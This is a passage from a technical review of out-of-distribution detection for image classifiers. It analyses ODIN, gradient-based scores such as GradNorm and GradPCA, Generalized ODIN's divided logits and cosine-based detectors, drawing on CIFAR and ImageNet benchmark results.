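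Subtracting the mean logit may make little difference in practice. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared ODIN with the largest logit alone on two CIFAR-100 networks. Average FPR95 was 63.98% for ODIN and 63.96% for the largest logit on one network, and 68.15% for both scores on the other. A likely reason is that the mean logit is nearly the same for every input. The usual training loss never changes the sum of the class weight vectors, while weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pulls that sum towards zero.

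### The step on the input

ODIN's second change is to alter the image before scoring it:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the score of the predicted class. Each pixel's contribution to the score is then positive, so to first order the contributions add up without cancelling:

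$$\log S(\tilde x;T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\|_1$$

The L1 norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. At a high temperature $\log S$ is approximately $G/T$ plus a constant, so the same result holds for the logit gap:

$$G(\tilde x) \approx G(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x G(x)\|_1$$

ODIN thus ranks inputs by their logit gap plus a term that measures how strongly that gap responds to the pixels. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so tiny changes to each one can add up to a large change in the gap. Suppose an ID image and an OOD image both have a gap of 8, and the average absolute derivative per pixel value is 1 for the ID image and 0.5 for the OOD image. With $\varepsilon = 0.0014$, the gaps rise by about 4.3 and 2.2, so the ID image now scores higher.

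As with the perturbed Mahalanobis score, the step helps only if ID and OOD images respond differently. In ODIN, ID images must have larger gradient norms. Liang and colleagues observed this in their networks but did not derive it from theory. CIFAR-10 images had larger gradient norms than most OOD images, even among images with equal softmax scores. A very large step hurt detection, probably because the first-order approximation breaks down.

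Temperature scaling adds almost no computation to MSP's single forward pass, while the input perturbation adds a backward pass and a second forward pass.

### The results of 2017

The best-known result is for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with crops from Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data. ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% and raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%, with a temperature of 1,000. This was the state of the art at the time, but the full Mahalanobis detector surpassed ODIN the following year. The improvement also varied greatly between networks and datasets, as these FPR95 figures from the same paper show:

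| Network | ID data | OOD data | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
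| DenseNet | 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

The Wide ResNet classified CIFAR-10 more accurately than the DenseNet but benefited much less from ODIN. The benefit was small or almost absent on near-OOD data. Some far-OOD tests were also easier than they look. Zhang and colleagues excluded the resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN from their benchmark because obvious artifacts in the images make detection trivial.

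The parameter settings show what each change contributed. For cropped LSUN images with the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the best step size was zero, so temperature scaling alone cut FPR95 from 39.3% to 8.7%. For noise images with the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the best temperature was 1, so the drop in FPR95 from 88.3% to 0.5% on uniform noise and from 95.4% to 0.2% on Gaussian noise came entirely from input perturbation.

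Liang and colleagues chose these settings with 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 step sizes from 0 to 0.004, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. Hsu and colleagues noted that this gives a separately tuned $\varepsilon$ for each OOD dataset, although a deployed detector can use only one. Their method chooses $\varepsilon$ from ID data alone.

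Liang and colleagues also tuned the CIFAR-10 DenseNet on one OOD dataset and tested it on the others. The results were usually the same, but cropped LSUN was an exception. Its FPR95 was 8.1% with its own settings and 13.8% with settings from any other dataset. The settings tuned on cropped LSUN raised FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%. These losses are small compared with the improvement over MSP, but in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which tunes on separate validation data, ODIN did worse than MSP on near-OOD images.

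The classifier makes more errors on the ID images that ODIN rejects than on those it accepts. With the threshold set to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 images, the DenseNet classified about 98.5% of the accepted images correctly, but only around 82% of the rejected ones. Some false alarms therefore prevent a wrong answer.

### Using the size of a gradient as the score

ODIN uses a gradient only to alter the input, and its score is still a softmax probability. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) proposes GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient as the score. GradNorm differentiates with respect to the network's weights instead of the pixels and leaves both unchanged.

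The gradient comes from a loss that measures how far the predicted probabilities $p_c$ are from uniform. This loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \log p_c - \log K$$

Its derivative with respect to the logit $\ell_c$ is $p_c - 1/K$. Since $\ell_c = w_c^\top z + b_c$, the gradient with respect to the last-layer weights $w_c$ is $(p_c - 1/K)\,z$. Adding up the absolute values of all its entries gives the score:

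$$\text{GradNorm}(x) = \|z\|_1 \cdot \sum_c \left|p_c - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

The score is high when the feature has a large L1 norm and the prediction is confident, and computing it requires no backward pass. The deviations $p_c - 1/K$ in the second factor add up to zero, so if only the top class has a probability above $1/K$, this factor equals $2(\text{MSP} - 1/K)$ and ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. For confident predictions, GradNorm is therefore roughly MSP multiplied by the feature's L1 norm.

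On a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.70% over four OOD datasets, compared with 72.99% for ODIN. The next best detector was the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, at 71.03%. Each of GradNorm's two factors did much worse alone, with an FPR95 of 71.00% for feature length and 73.18% for the output factor. GradNorm was less effective on larger networks, and its FPR95 was about ten points higher on a version of the same ResNet three times as wide.

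The choice of loss determines whether ID inputs have large or small gradients. Huang and colleagues also tried the ordinary training loss, with the predicted class as the target. This loss has a small gradient when the prediction is confident, so they treated small gradients as a sign that an input was ID. FPR95 on SUN, a set of scene photographs, was 48 points worse. The formula helps explain this result, because the output factor becomes $2(1 - \text{MSP})$, which shrinks as confidence rises, while a long feature still makes the product larger. For ID inputs with long features, the two factors therefore have opposite effects on the gradient's size.

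GradNorm performs very unevenly in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The table compares its AUROC with MSP's. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

| ID dataset | GradNorm, near-OOD | MSP, near-OOD | GradNorm, far-OOD | MSP, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.90% | 88.03% | 57.55% | 90.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.13% | 80.27% | 69.14% | 77.76% |
| ImageNet-200 | 72.75% | 83.34% | 84.26% | 90.13% |
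| ImageNet-1K | 72.96% | 76.02% | 90.25% | 85.23% |

GradNorm beats MSP only on the far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, and on CIFAR-10 it is not much better than chance. Since the output factor ranks confident predictions much as MSP does, the poor CIFAR-10 result must come mainly from feature length.

### When gradient scores work

In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) tested the two factors separately. They multiplied each of several scores computed from the network's output by feature length. The small-dataset column shows the average AUROC over all six pairings of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet column shows the average over four OOD datasets.

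| Output score | Small datasets, alone | Small datasets, times length | ImageNet, alone | ImageNet, times length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.2% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 82.1% |
| GradNorm's output factor | 93.5% | 90.6% | 81.6% | 86.4% |
| Energy | 91.0% | 89.6% | 82.7% | 87.9% |

GradNorm is the second row multiplied by feature length. On the small datasets, its output factor alone did better than the full score, and on ImageNet, the energy score multiplied by feature length did better than GradNorm. Igoe and colleagues concluded that GradNorm works because it combines feature length with the output, and that simpler calculations could provide whatever its gradients add.

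They also designed a score to test the idea that gradients reflect how much a network would have to relearn to handle a new input. The score's average AUROC was 92.5% with last-layer gradients and 78.7% with gradients from the whole network, although the idea implies that gradients from the earlier layers, which extract the features, should be especially informative. Huang and colleagues had also found that GradNorm worked best with the last layer, with an FPR95 of 54.70% compared with 69.35% for all parameters.

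Feature length can help on one network and hurt on another, even with the same ID dataset. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, Igoe and colleagues found that multiplying the output factor by feature length raised its AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%. With a different CIFAR-10 network, GradNorm averaged 57.55% on a set of far-OOD datasets that includes SVHN. This agrees with Müller and Hein's finding that the lengths of ID and OOD features depend heavily on how a network was trained.

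Seleznova and colleagues offer a more general explanation of when gradient scores work, based on the direction of gradients instead of their size. In a well-trained classifier, inputs of the same class tend to have similar weight gradients, while those of different classes have little in common. The gradients of ID inputs therefore lie close to a small subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes. Their detector, GradPCA, works as follows:

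1. It computes the average gradient $g_c$ for each class in the training data, and the mean $\bar g$ of these averages.
2. It finds the principal components of the differences $g_c - \bar g$, which span the subspace.
3. For a new input with gradient $g$, it returns the share of the length of $g - \bar g$ that lies in the subspace, $\|P(g-\bar g)\|/\|g-\bar g\|$, where $P$ is the projection onto it.

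An ID input should score close to one. The method can detect an OOD input only if that input's gradient points partly outside the subspace. Seleznova and colleagues proved that no detector of this kind can work if the ID data fill the whole space.

One study distinguishes detectors that model regularities in in-distribution (ID) data, such as GradPCA, Mahalanobis and KNN, from detectors that look for abnormal behaviour, such as ODIN. It compared them on pairs of networks with similar accuracy, one pretrained on a large general dataset and the other trained only on the ID data. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score had a much lower FPR95 than ODIN with the pretrained network (42.71% against 63.98%), but a higher one with the network trained only on ID data (73.15% against 68.15%).

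Gradient methods fell into both groups. With the pretrained network, GradPCA had an FPR95 of 27.87%, while two versions of GAIA, a gradient method that looks for abnormal patterns, had 69.80% and 78.69%. What a detector looks for in gradients seems to matter more than whether it uses them.

But this account doesn't explain GradNorm's uneven record, for which the effect of feature length remains the better explanation. Seleznova and colleagues did not test GradNorm, and both the CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet-1K networks in the OpenOOD comparison were trained only on their ID data.

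*Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) uses gradients to identify the feature components responsible for spurious confidence. It suppresses these components before the network produces its output and estimates the effect with a first-order approximation.

### Training a network to suit ODIN

ODIN's input step helps only if ID images have larger input gradients, so Jevnisek and Avidan (2022), in *Learning ODIN*, tried to build this property into the network. They added a term called the Gradient Quotient to the usual cross-entropy loss:

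$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{\|\nabla_x p_y\|_1}{\sum_{j\neq y}\|\nabla_x p_j\|_1}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the true class $y$. Training uses only ID images, and ODIN then runs on the finished network as usual. The table shows the results without and with the extra term, averaged over ten OOD datasets:

| ID data and network | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simplified ResNet | 36.57% → 30.19% | 90.51% → 91.94% | 92.19% → 93.29% |
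| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 27.75% → 25.14% | 89.09% → 93.55% | 95.27% → 94.26% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 35.33% → 27.63% | 89.03% → 89.08% | 95.21% → 95.56% |
| CIFAR-100, simplified ResNet | 55.81% → 60.13% | 83.69% → 83.46% | 70.93% → 71.17% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 63.42% → 60.31% | 85.95% → 86.88% | 78.40% → 77.72% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 59.81% → 58.23% | 84.46% → 81.98% | 78.40% → 78.27% |

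FPR95 improved in five of the six comparisons. Accuracy fell in three, by at most one percentage point, and rose in the other three. The benefit was less clear on CIFAR-100, where AUROC fell on two of the three networks.

As intended, training with the extra term on CIFAR-10 gave ID images a wider range of gradient norms and larger logit gaps, while the gaps for OOD images hardly changed. It is less clear why the term has this effect, because Jevnisek and Avidan want the true class to have a larger gradient than the others, but minimising the loss as printed would make the quotient smaller.

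With the chosen weight of $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, the term also adds at most a millionth to the loss. This is because the class probabilities add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero and the quotient can never exceed one. Raising $\lambda$ in steps up to 0.1 changed AUROC by less than half a point. Ordinary variation between training runs may therefore account for some of the differences in the table, though probably not for the 4.5-point gain in AUROC on ResNet-18. In Zhang and colleagues' three training runs on CIFAR-10, ODIN's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on far-OOD data and 1.9 on near-OOD data.

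## Generalized ODIN: splitting confidence into two parts

ODIN needs a temperature and a step size, and Liang and colleagues chose both with images from the OOD dataset under test. Generalized ODIN (GODIN), which Hsu and colleagues published in 2020, needs no OOD images. During training, the network learns to compute a separate temperature for each input, and developers choose the step size with a validation set of ID images. However, they have to replace the last layer and train the network with the new one, which somewhat reduces accuracy on CIFAR-100.

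### Confidence as a quotient

A softmax classifier assumes that its input is ID. Hsu and colleagues make this assumption explicit with the definition of conditional probability:

$$p(y \mid \text{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, \text{in} \mid x)}{p(\text{in} \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the probability that $x$ is in-distribution, and the numerator is the probability that $x$ is in-distribution and belongs to class $y$. Both should be low for an unfamiliar image. In Hsu and colleagues' example, the numerator is 0.09 for the most likely class and the denominator is 0.1. Either value would be enough to flag the image as unfamiliar, but the classifier's confidence is their quotient, which is 0.9 even though the image has only a 10% chance of being in-distribution.

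An ordinary classifier outputs only the quotient. A network could learn the two probabilities directly from labelled examples of ID and OOD inputs, but Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to learn them without such labels. Instead, they build the form of the equation into the network, so that its two parts may come to behave like the two probabilities.

### The divided logit

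In GODIN, the logit of class $c$ is

$$\ell_c(x) = \frac{h_c(x)}{g(x)}$$

A small extra branch computes the divisor from the feature $z$:

$$g(x) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{BN}(w_g^\top z + b_g)\big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. BN stands for batch normalisation, which standardises the branch's output over a batch of training images. Hsu and colleagues tried three forms of $h_c$, whose names begin with "DeConf" for "decomposed confidence":

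- DeConf-I uses the inner product, $h_c = w_c^\top z + b_c$, as an ordinary classifier does.
- DeConf-E uses the negative squared Euclidean distance, $h_c = -\|z - w_c\|^2$.
- DeConf-C uses the cosine of the angle between the feature and the class weights, $h_c = w_c^\top z / (\|w_c\|\,\|z\|)$.

Training applies the softmax to the quotients $h_c(x)/g(x)$ and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, on labelled in-distribution images. All classes share the same positive $g(x)$, so the class with the largest quotient also has the largest $h_c(x)$. For detection, GODIN scores the input by $\max_c h_c(x)$ or by $g(x)$ instead of the quotient.

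Dividing by $g$ is equivalent to using a softmax with temperature $g(x)$. ODIN applies one very high temperature to all inputs after training, whereas GODIN's temperature is below one, varies between inputs and is used during training. As in ODIN, only input perturbation, which is optional, requires the gradient with respect to the image.

An example with two classes shows what the split can achieve:

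| Input | $h$ | $g$ | Logits | MSP | $\max_c h_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.1 | (8, 1) | 0.9991 | 0.8 |
| B | (0.3, 0.05) | 0.03 | (10, 1.67) | 0.9998 | 0.3 |

Both inputs have a softmax confidence above 0.999, and MSP ranks B as slightly more familiar than A. The largest $h$ clearly separates them and ranks A as more familiar, as does $g$.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

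The example works because B has a small $h$, but the loss doesn't require that. Tripling both of B's parts gives $h = (0.9, 0.15)$ and $g = 0.09$. The logits, the softmax confidence and the loss all stay the same, yet $\max h$ now ranks B above A. The same holds for any positive function $a(x)$:

$$\frac{a(x)\,h_c(x)}{a(x)\,g(x)} = \frac{h_c(x)}{g(x)}$$

Many pairs of $h$ and $g$ therefore fit the training data equally well but rank inputs differently. Cross-entropy alone cannot make $g(x)$ equal $p(\text{in} \mid x)$.

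Training pushes $h_c$ and $g$ away from the two probabilities. If they equalled the probabilities exactly, every quotient would be a class probability between 0 and 1. The network puts these quotients through a softmax, so with ten classes the top output could reach at most $e/(e+9)$, or about 0.23, even for a perfectly clear image, and cross-entropy penalises such low confidence. In DeConf-E, $h_c$ can't be a probability because it is never positive.

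Hsu and colleagues argue for a weaker tendency. An example in a dense region of the training data easily gets a large $h$, so there is little to gain from a smaller $g$. If an example lies in a sparse region, $h$ tends to be smaller and the network can still reduce the loss by lowering $g$. With two classes, the pressure on $g$ has a simple formula. Let $\Delta$ be the true class's $h$ minus the other class's. Then

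$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta/g}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \frac{\Delta}{g^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta/g}}$$

For a correctly classified example, $\Delta$ is positive and training lowers $g$. This effect almost vanishes once $\Delta$ is many times larger than $g$, which agrees with the paper's account. For a misclassified example, $\Delta$ is negative and training raises $g$. A confusing training image can therefore end up with a high $g$, which makes sense if $g$ is a temperature but not if it is the probability that the image is in-distribution.

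The cosine form limits how much the network can rescale $h$. A cosine doesn't depend on the length of the feature, so the network can't raise $h$ by making features longer. A cosine also can't exceed one, so the network could triple B's values but not quadruple them, which would require a cosine of 1.2. The network can still scale $h$ down. If a feature gains a component at right angles to all the class weights, every cosine shrinks by the same factor, and a smaller $g$ can compensate.

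Hsu and colleagues concede that the quotient form "does not necessarily guarantee" the intended split, and that the choice of $h$ and $g$ affects how likely the split is. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether either part works as an OOD score.

### Choosing the step size without OOD images

GODIN perturbs the image as ODIN does, except that the step raises GODIN's own score $S$, which is $\max_c h_c$ or $g$. With $\tilde x$ as the perturbed image, the step size is the one that gives ID validation images the highest total score:

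$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in \text{ID validation}} S(\tilde x)$$

Hsu and colleagues tried only six values of $\varepsilon$, doubling from 0.0025 to 0.08. They suggest halving the best value, because on such a coarse grid it can overshoot. The search needs no class labels and produces a single $\varepsilon$ for all OOD datasets.

The rule relies on Liang and colleagues' observation that perturbation raises the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, but it measures the rise only for ID images. If the scores of a particular kind of OOD image rise just as much, the rule can choose a step that makes detection worse.

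### The untuned comparison

Hsu and colleagues compared DeConf-C with versions of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector that also use no OOD images. They fixed ODIN's temperature at 1,000, weighted all layers equally in the Mahalanobis score, and chose $\varepsilon$ for all three methods by the new rule. The table shows the TNR at 95% TPR for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs. iSUN is another collection of scene photographs.

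| OOD data | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 18.9% | 35.3% | 43.3% | 77.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 25.3% | 56.0% | 63.5% | 87.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 22.3% | 59.4% | 82.0% | 93.3% |
| LSUN, cropped | 23.0% | 53.0% | 31.6% | 75.0% |
| LSUN, resized | 23.7% | 64.0% | 82.6% | 93.8% |
| iSUN | 21.5% | 58.4% | 81.2% | 92.5% |
| Uniform noise | 2.95% | 66.1% | 100% | 100% |
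| Gaussian noise | 0.06% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |

On SVHN, FPR95 was 81.1% with MSP, 56.7% with the Mahalanobis score and 23.0% with DeConf-C. DeConf-C was best or tied for best on all eight datasets. Its lead was smaller on CIFAR-10, where it caught 94.0% of SVHN images and the Mahalanobis detector caught 90.6%. Also on CIFAR-10, ODIN without tuning had a lower AUROC than MSP on five of the eight datasets. With the CIFAR-100 network, its results on Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 47 points, which means it caught almost all of the noise in one run and almost none in the other two.

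The SVHN row is probably the most informative. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani found in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) that the cropped images distributed with ODIN have a black border two pixels wide. Removing it from the LSUN crops lowered ODIN's AUROC on a CIFAR-100 DenseNet from 94.72% to 87.89%. The resized images have the artifacts that led Zhang and colleagues to exclude these images from their benchmark. None of the eight datasets is near-OOD.

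Four of GODIN's authors later took part in a test that included near-OOD images. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used a Wide ResNet and omitted the input perturbation. The cosine version had these AUROCs:

| ID data | OOD data | MSP | Cosine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.37% | 95.39% |
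| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, resized | 81.65% | 82.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.68% | 76.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.93% | 92.28% |

The large improvement on SVHN persisted, but the method did worse than MSP on near-OOD images when CIFAR-100 was the ID dataset. On resized Tiny ImageNet it was barely better than MSP, although Techapanurak and colleagues had reached 95.84% with a nearly identical method and the same architecture. Different resizing of the images could explain the gap, in which case part of the original improvement came from artifacts in the image files.

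### Which parts matter

Hsu and colleagues also trained ResNet-34 networks with each form of $h$, with and without the learned divisor. The table gives AUROCs without input perturbation, averaged over the eight OOD datasets. In the "no divisor" columns, $g$ is fixed at one.

| Form of $h$ | CIFAR-10, no divisor | CIFAR-10, $\max h$ | CIFAR-10, $g$ | CIFAR-100, no divisor | CIFAR-100, $\max h$ | CIFAR-100, $g$ |
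|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 89.3% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 72.5% | 72.3% | 56.6% |
| Euclidean | 91.7% | 98.1% | 95.4% | 76.8% | 95.1% | 46.6% |
| Cosine | 75.4% | 97.9% | 87.7% | 57.0% | 94.2% | 59.3% |

On CIFAR-10, both $g$ and $h$ worked as OOD scores for all three forms. On CIFAR-100, $g$ was close to chance on average and far below it in some tests. DeConf-E's $g$ had an AUROC of 7.75% on Gaussian noise, which means it was usually higher for noise than for real CIFAR-100 images, so $g$ can't be a usable estimate of $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ here. The inner-product $h$ also failed on CIFAR-100, doing no better than an ordinary classifier's MSP.

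The jump from 57.0% to 94.2% for the cosine form overstates what the learned divisor $g$ contributes. Without a divisor, cosine logits lie between −1 and 1, which limits the top softmax probability to about 45% with ten classes and 7% with 100. The network therefore can't assign high probability to its training labels. A cosine classifier needs a larger scale, but a constant divisor might provide it. The Euclidean form has no such ceiling, so its rise from 76.8% to 95.1% is better evidence for learning $g$.

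Hsu and colleagues suspected that $g$ failed on CIFAR-100 because of overfitting. They retrained the networks with dropout, which set 70% of the feature's components to zero at random during training. This raised the average AUROC of $g$ from 56.6% to 80.0% in DeConf-I and from 46.6% to 82.5% in DeConf-E, but it lowered the AUROC of $\max h$ from 95.1% to 88.3% in DeConf-E and from 94.2% to 84.8% in DeConf-C. They think the missing components disturb the comparison between a feature and the class weights. The best results on CIFAR-100 therefore came from $\max h$ in the Euclidean and cosine forms, without dropout.

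Input perturbation contributed much less than the choice of $h$. On CIFAR-100, it raised the average AUROC from 94.2% to 96.2% for DeConf-C and from 95.1% to 96.5% for DeConf-E, although the weak DeConf-I gained 11 points. On CIFAR-10, DeConf-C averaged 97.8% with perturbation and 97.9% without. With the CIFAR-10 networks, perturbation made all three forms worse on SVHN, and DeConf-I fell from 98.3% to 96.8%.

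Noh, Jeong and Lee (2023), in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, criticised the rule for choosing $\varepsilon$ because it doesn't suit every OOD dataset. In their tests with a different score, a large step improved detection of SVHN but worsened detection of iSUN.

The amount of training data and the number of classes made a larger difference than the type and depth of the network, which had little effect on DeConf-E, DeConf-C or the Mahalanobis detector. When Hsu and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector needed the fewest images, but the DeConf variants generally surpassed it once they had enough data. When they increased the number of CIFAR-100 classes, DeConf-E and DeConf-C held up best. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many images per class, so either difference could explain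 why $g$ failed on it.

### Cosine classifiers without the probabilistic story

Techapanurak and colleagues arrived at almost the same network independently, without splitting a probability. They multiply each cosine by a positive scale that the network predicts from the feature:

$$\ell_c = s(x)\cos\theta_c, \qquad s(x) = \exp\big(\mathrm{BN}(w_s^\top z + b_s)\big)$$

In DeConf-C, the corresponding multiplier is $1/g = 1 + e^{-u}$, where $u$ is the output of the branch before the sigmoid. The network can learn either sign for $u$, so the only real difference between the multipliers is the added $1$. Techapanurak and colleagues also use the largest cosine as the score, but they don't perturb the image.

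On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, this method had an AUROC of 96.90% against SVHN, compared with 95.9% for DeConf-C with perturbation. On the five other image datasets that both groups used, the two methods differed by less than 1.5 points in either direction. Perturbation therefore seems to add little to a cosine score. Leaving it out also saves time, as this method took 0.08 seconds to process a batch of 128 images, compared with 0.19 for ODIN and 0.67 for the full Mahalanobis detector.

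The most useful experiment for interpreting GODIN compares predicted scales with fixed ones. Techapanurak and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with different last layers and measured AUROC on resized Tiny ImageNet:

| Last layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, scored by MSP | 89.22% | 76.59% |
| Ordinary logits with a predicted scale | 95.74% | 88.70% |
| Cosine, scale fixed at 16 | 94.09% | 82.76% |
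| Cosine, scale fixed at 32 | 96.53% | 89.02% |
| Cosine, scale fixed at 64 | 87.06% | 95.66% |
| Cosine, scale fixed at 128 | 62.02% | 94.82% |
| Cosine, predicted scale | 95.16% | 91.30% |
| Cosine, predicted scale, no weight decay on the last layer | 97.66% | 95.84% |

A constant scale of 64 did almost as well on CIFAR-100 as the complete method. With a constant scale, no part of the network can represent $p(\text{in} \mid x)$, so the success of the cosine score doesn't depend on learning that probability. Predicting the scale is useful in practice because nobody has to choose a constant. The best constant for CIFAR-100 worked poorly on CIFAR-10, and finding the right value would require OOD images.

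Exempting the last layer from weight decay also added 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on CIFAR-100. Hsu and colleagues exempted the weights in $h$ too.

The cosine is also useful in ordinary networks. In *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out of Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Xiang (2023) split the largest logit into a cosine and a length factor. They found that the cosine accounts for much of the largest logit's success as an OOD score, while the length factor limits its performance.

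### Combining the cosine with Mahalanobis distance

Noh and colleagues came to a different conclusion about length in networks trained with cosine logits. They use a constant scale, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100, and report the same classification accuracy as with ordinary logits to within half a point. Their score divides the length of the feature by Mahalanobis distances from several blocks of the network:

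$$\mathrm{COD}(x) = \frac{\|z\|}{\prod_B d_B^2(x)}$$

Here $d_B^2$ is the squared distance to the nearest class mean in block $B$. Noh and colleagues scale the last feature to length one before computing its distance, as Mahalanobis++ later did for ordinary networks. Multiplying the distances avoids the layer weights that Lee and colleagues had to learn.

They justify the numerator by rewriting the cosine:

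$$\cos\theta_c = \frac{w_c^\top z/\|w_c\|}{\|z\|}$$

Only the numerator depends on the class, so they match it with $p(y, \text{in} \mid x)$ and match $\|z\|$ with $p(\text{in} \mid x)$. This argument has the same gap as GODIN's, in a more extreme form. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of $z$, so the loss doesn't either, and it can't directly train the network to give familiar inputs longer features.

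The experimental evidence is better. Noh and colleagues blended CIFAR-10 images with SVHN images in varying proportions, and the average feature length fell as the share of SVHN rose. Detection results with a DenseNet were also strong. These are TNRs at 95% TPR with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, and the GODIN figures are Hsu and colleagues' own:

| OOD data | GODIN (DeConf-C) | COD |
|---|---|---|
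| SVHN | 77.0% | 82.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 87.8% | 89.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| LSUN, cropped | 75.0% | 95.1% |
| LSUN, resized | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| iSUN | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Mean | 86.6% | 91.0% |

About three quarters of the average gain comes from the cropped LSUN images, whose commonly used copies have black borders. The five-point improvement on SVHN is more convincing. On the other datasets, COD's main advantage is that it needs neither input perturbation nor a step size.

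A cosine classifier doesn't always require training from scratch. Noh and colleagues retrained only the last block and the classifier of ordinary DenseNets, using cosine logits for 20 epochs. The detector worked about as well as before, but classification accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.4% to 75.7% on CIFAR-100.

They also tested COD on ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-18. To select layers without OOD data, they treated training images rotated by 90 degrees as artificial OOD images and kept only the layers whose distances could detect them, which left just the last layer. With that layer, COD performed about as well as CSI, a method based on contrastive training, on most of the eight OOD datasets. It was clearly worse on food photographs, with an AUROC of 80.4% against CSI's 87.0%.

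### Later uses of a learned temperature

Tian and colleagues extended GODIN to make feature length useful as well as direction. They started from the gap between the largest logit and the mean logit, which ODIN uses to rank inputs at high temperatures. Without the constants $b_c$, it is a product of two factors:

$$G(x) = \|z\| \left(\max_c \|w_c\|\cos\theta_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \|w_c\|\cos\theta_c\right)$$

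They expected the length to respond mainly to changes of style and the bracket mainly to new classes. Their method, Geometric ODIN, trains the network with the logits

$$\ell_c = \frac{\|z\| + \beta(z)}{\alpha(z)}\,\|w_c\|\cos\theta_c$$

The function $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and has the same role as $g$. The function $\beta$ is positive and provides part of the length that a confident prediction needs, so $\|z\|$ can vary more between inputs. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives the inner-product form of GODIN.

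With CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD, adding $\beta$ and scoring by $G$ raised the AUROC from 83.75% to 95.77%. With CIFAR-10 as OOD, the same change lowered it from 79.24% to 71.42%. Scoring by the bracket alone gave 79.72% on this near-OOD test, but scoring by length alone gave only 60.70%, so including length in the score lowered the result.

The learned temperature also improved calibration. After training, Tian and colleagues froze the rest of the network and retrained only $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on validation data. On CIFAR-10, the resulting expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.001, compared with 0.015 for an ordinary network and 0.003 for one with a single tuned temperature. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error was 0.071, compared with 0.148 and 0.107 for the other two. This retraining doesn't change OOD detection, because $G$ uses only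 the feature and the class weights. Tian and colleagues interpret $\alpha$ as the probability of being in-distribution, but their detector doesn't use it.

Geometric ODIN builds on a calibration method from *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021), which used constants in place of the functions $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In that paper, training with the regularised version of the method raised the AUROC of feature length as an OOD score in all four comparisons, by 9 to 26 points.

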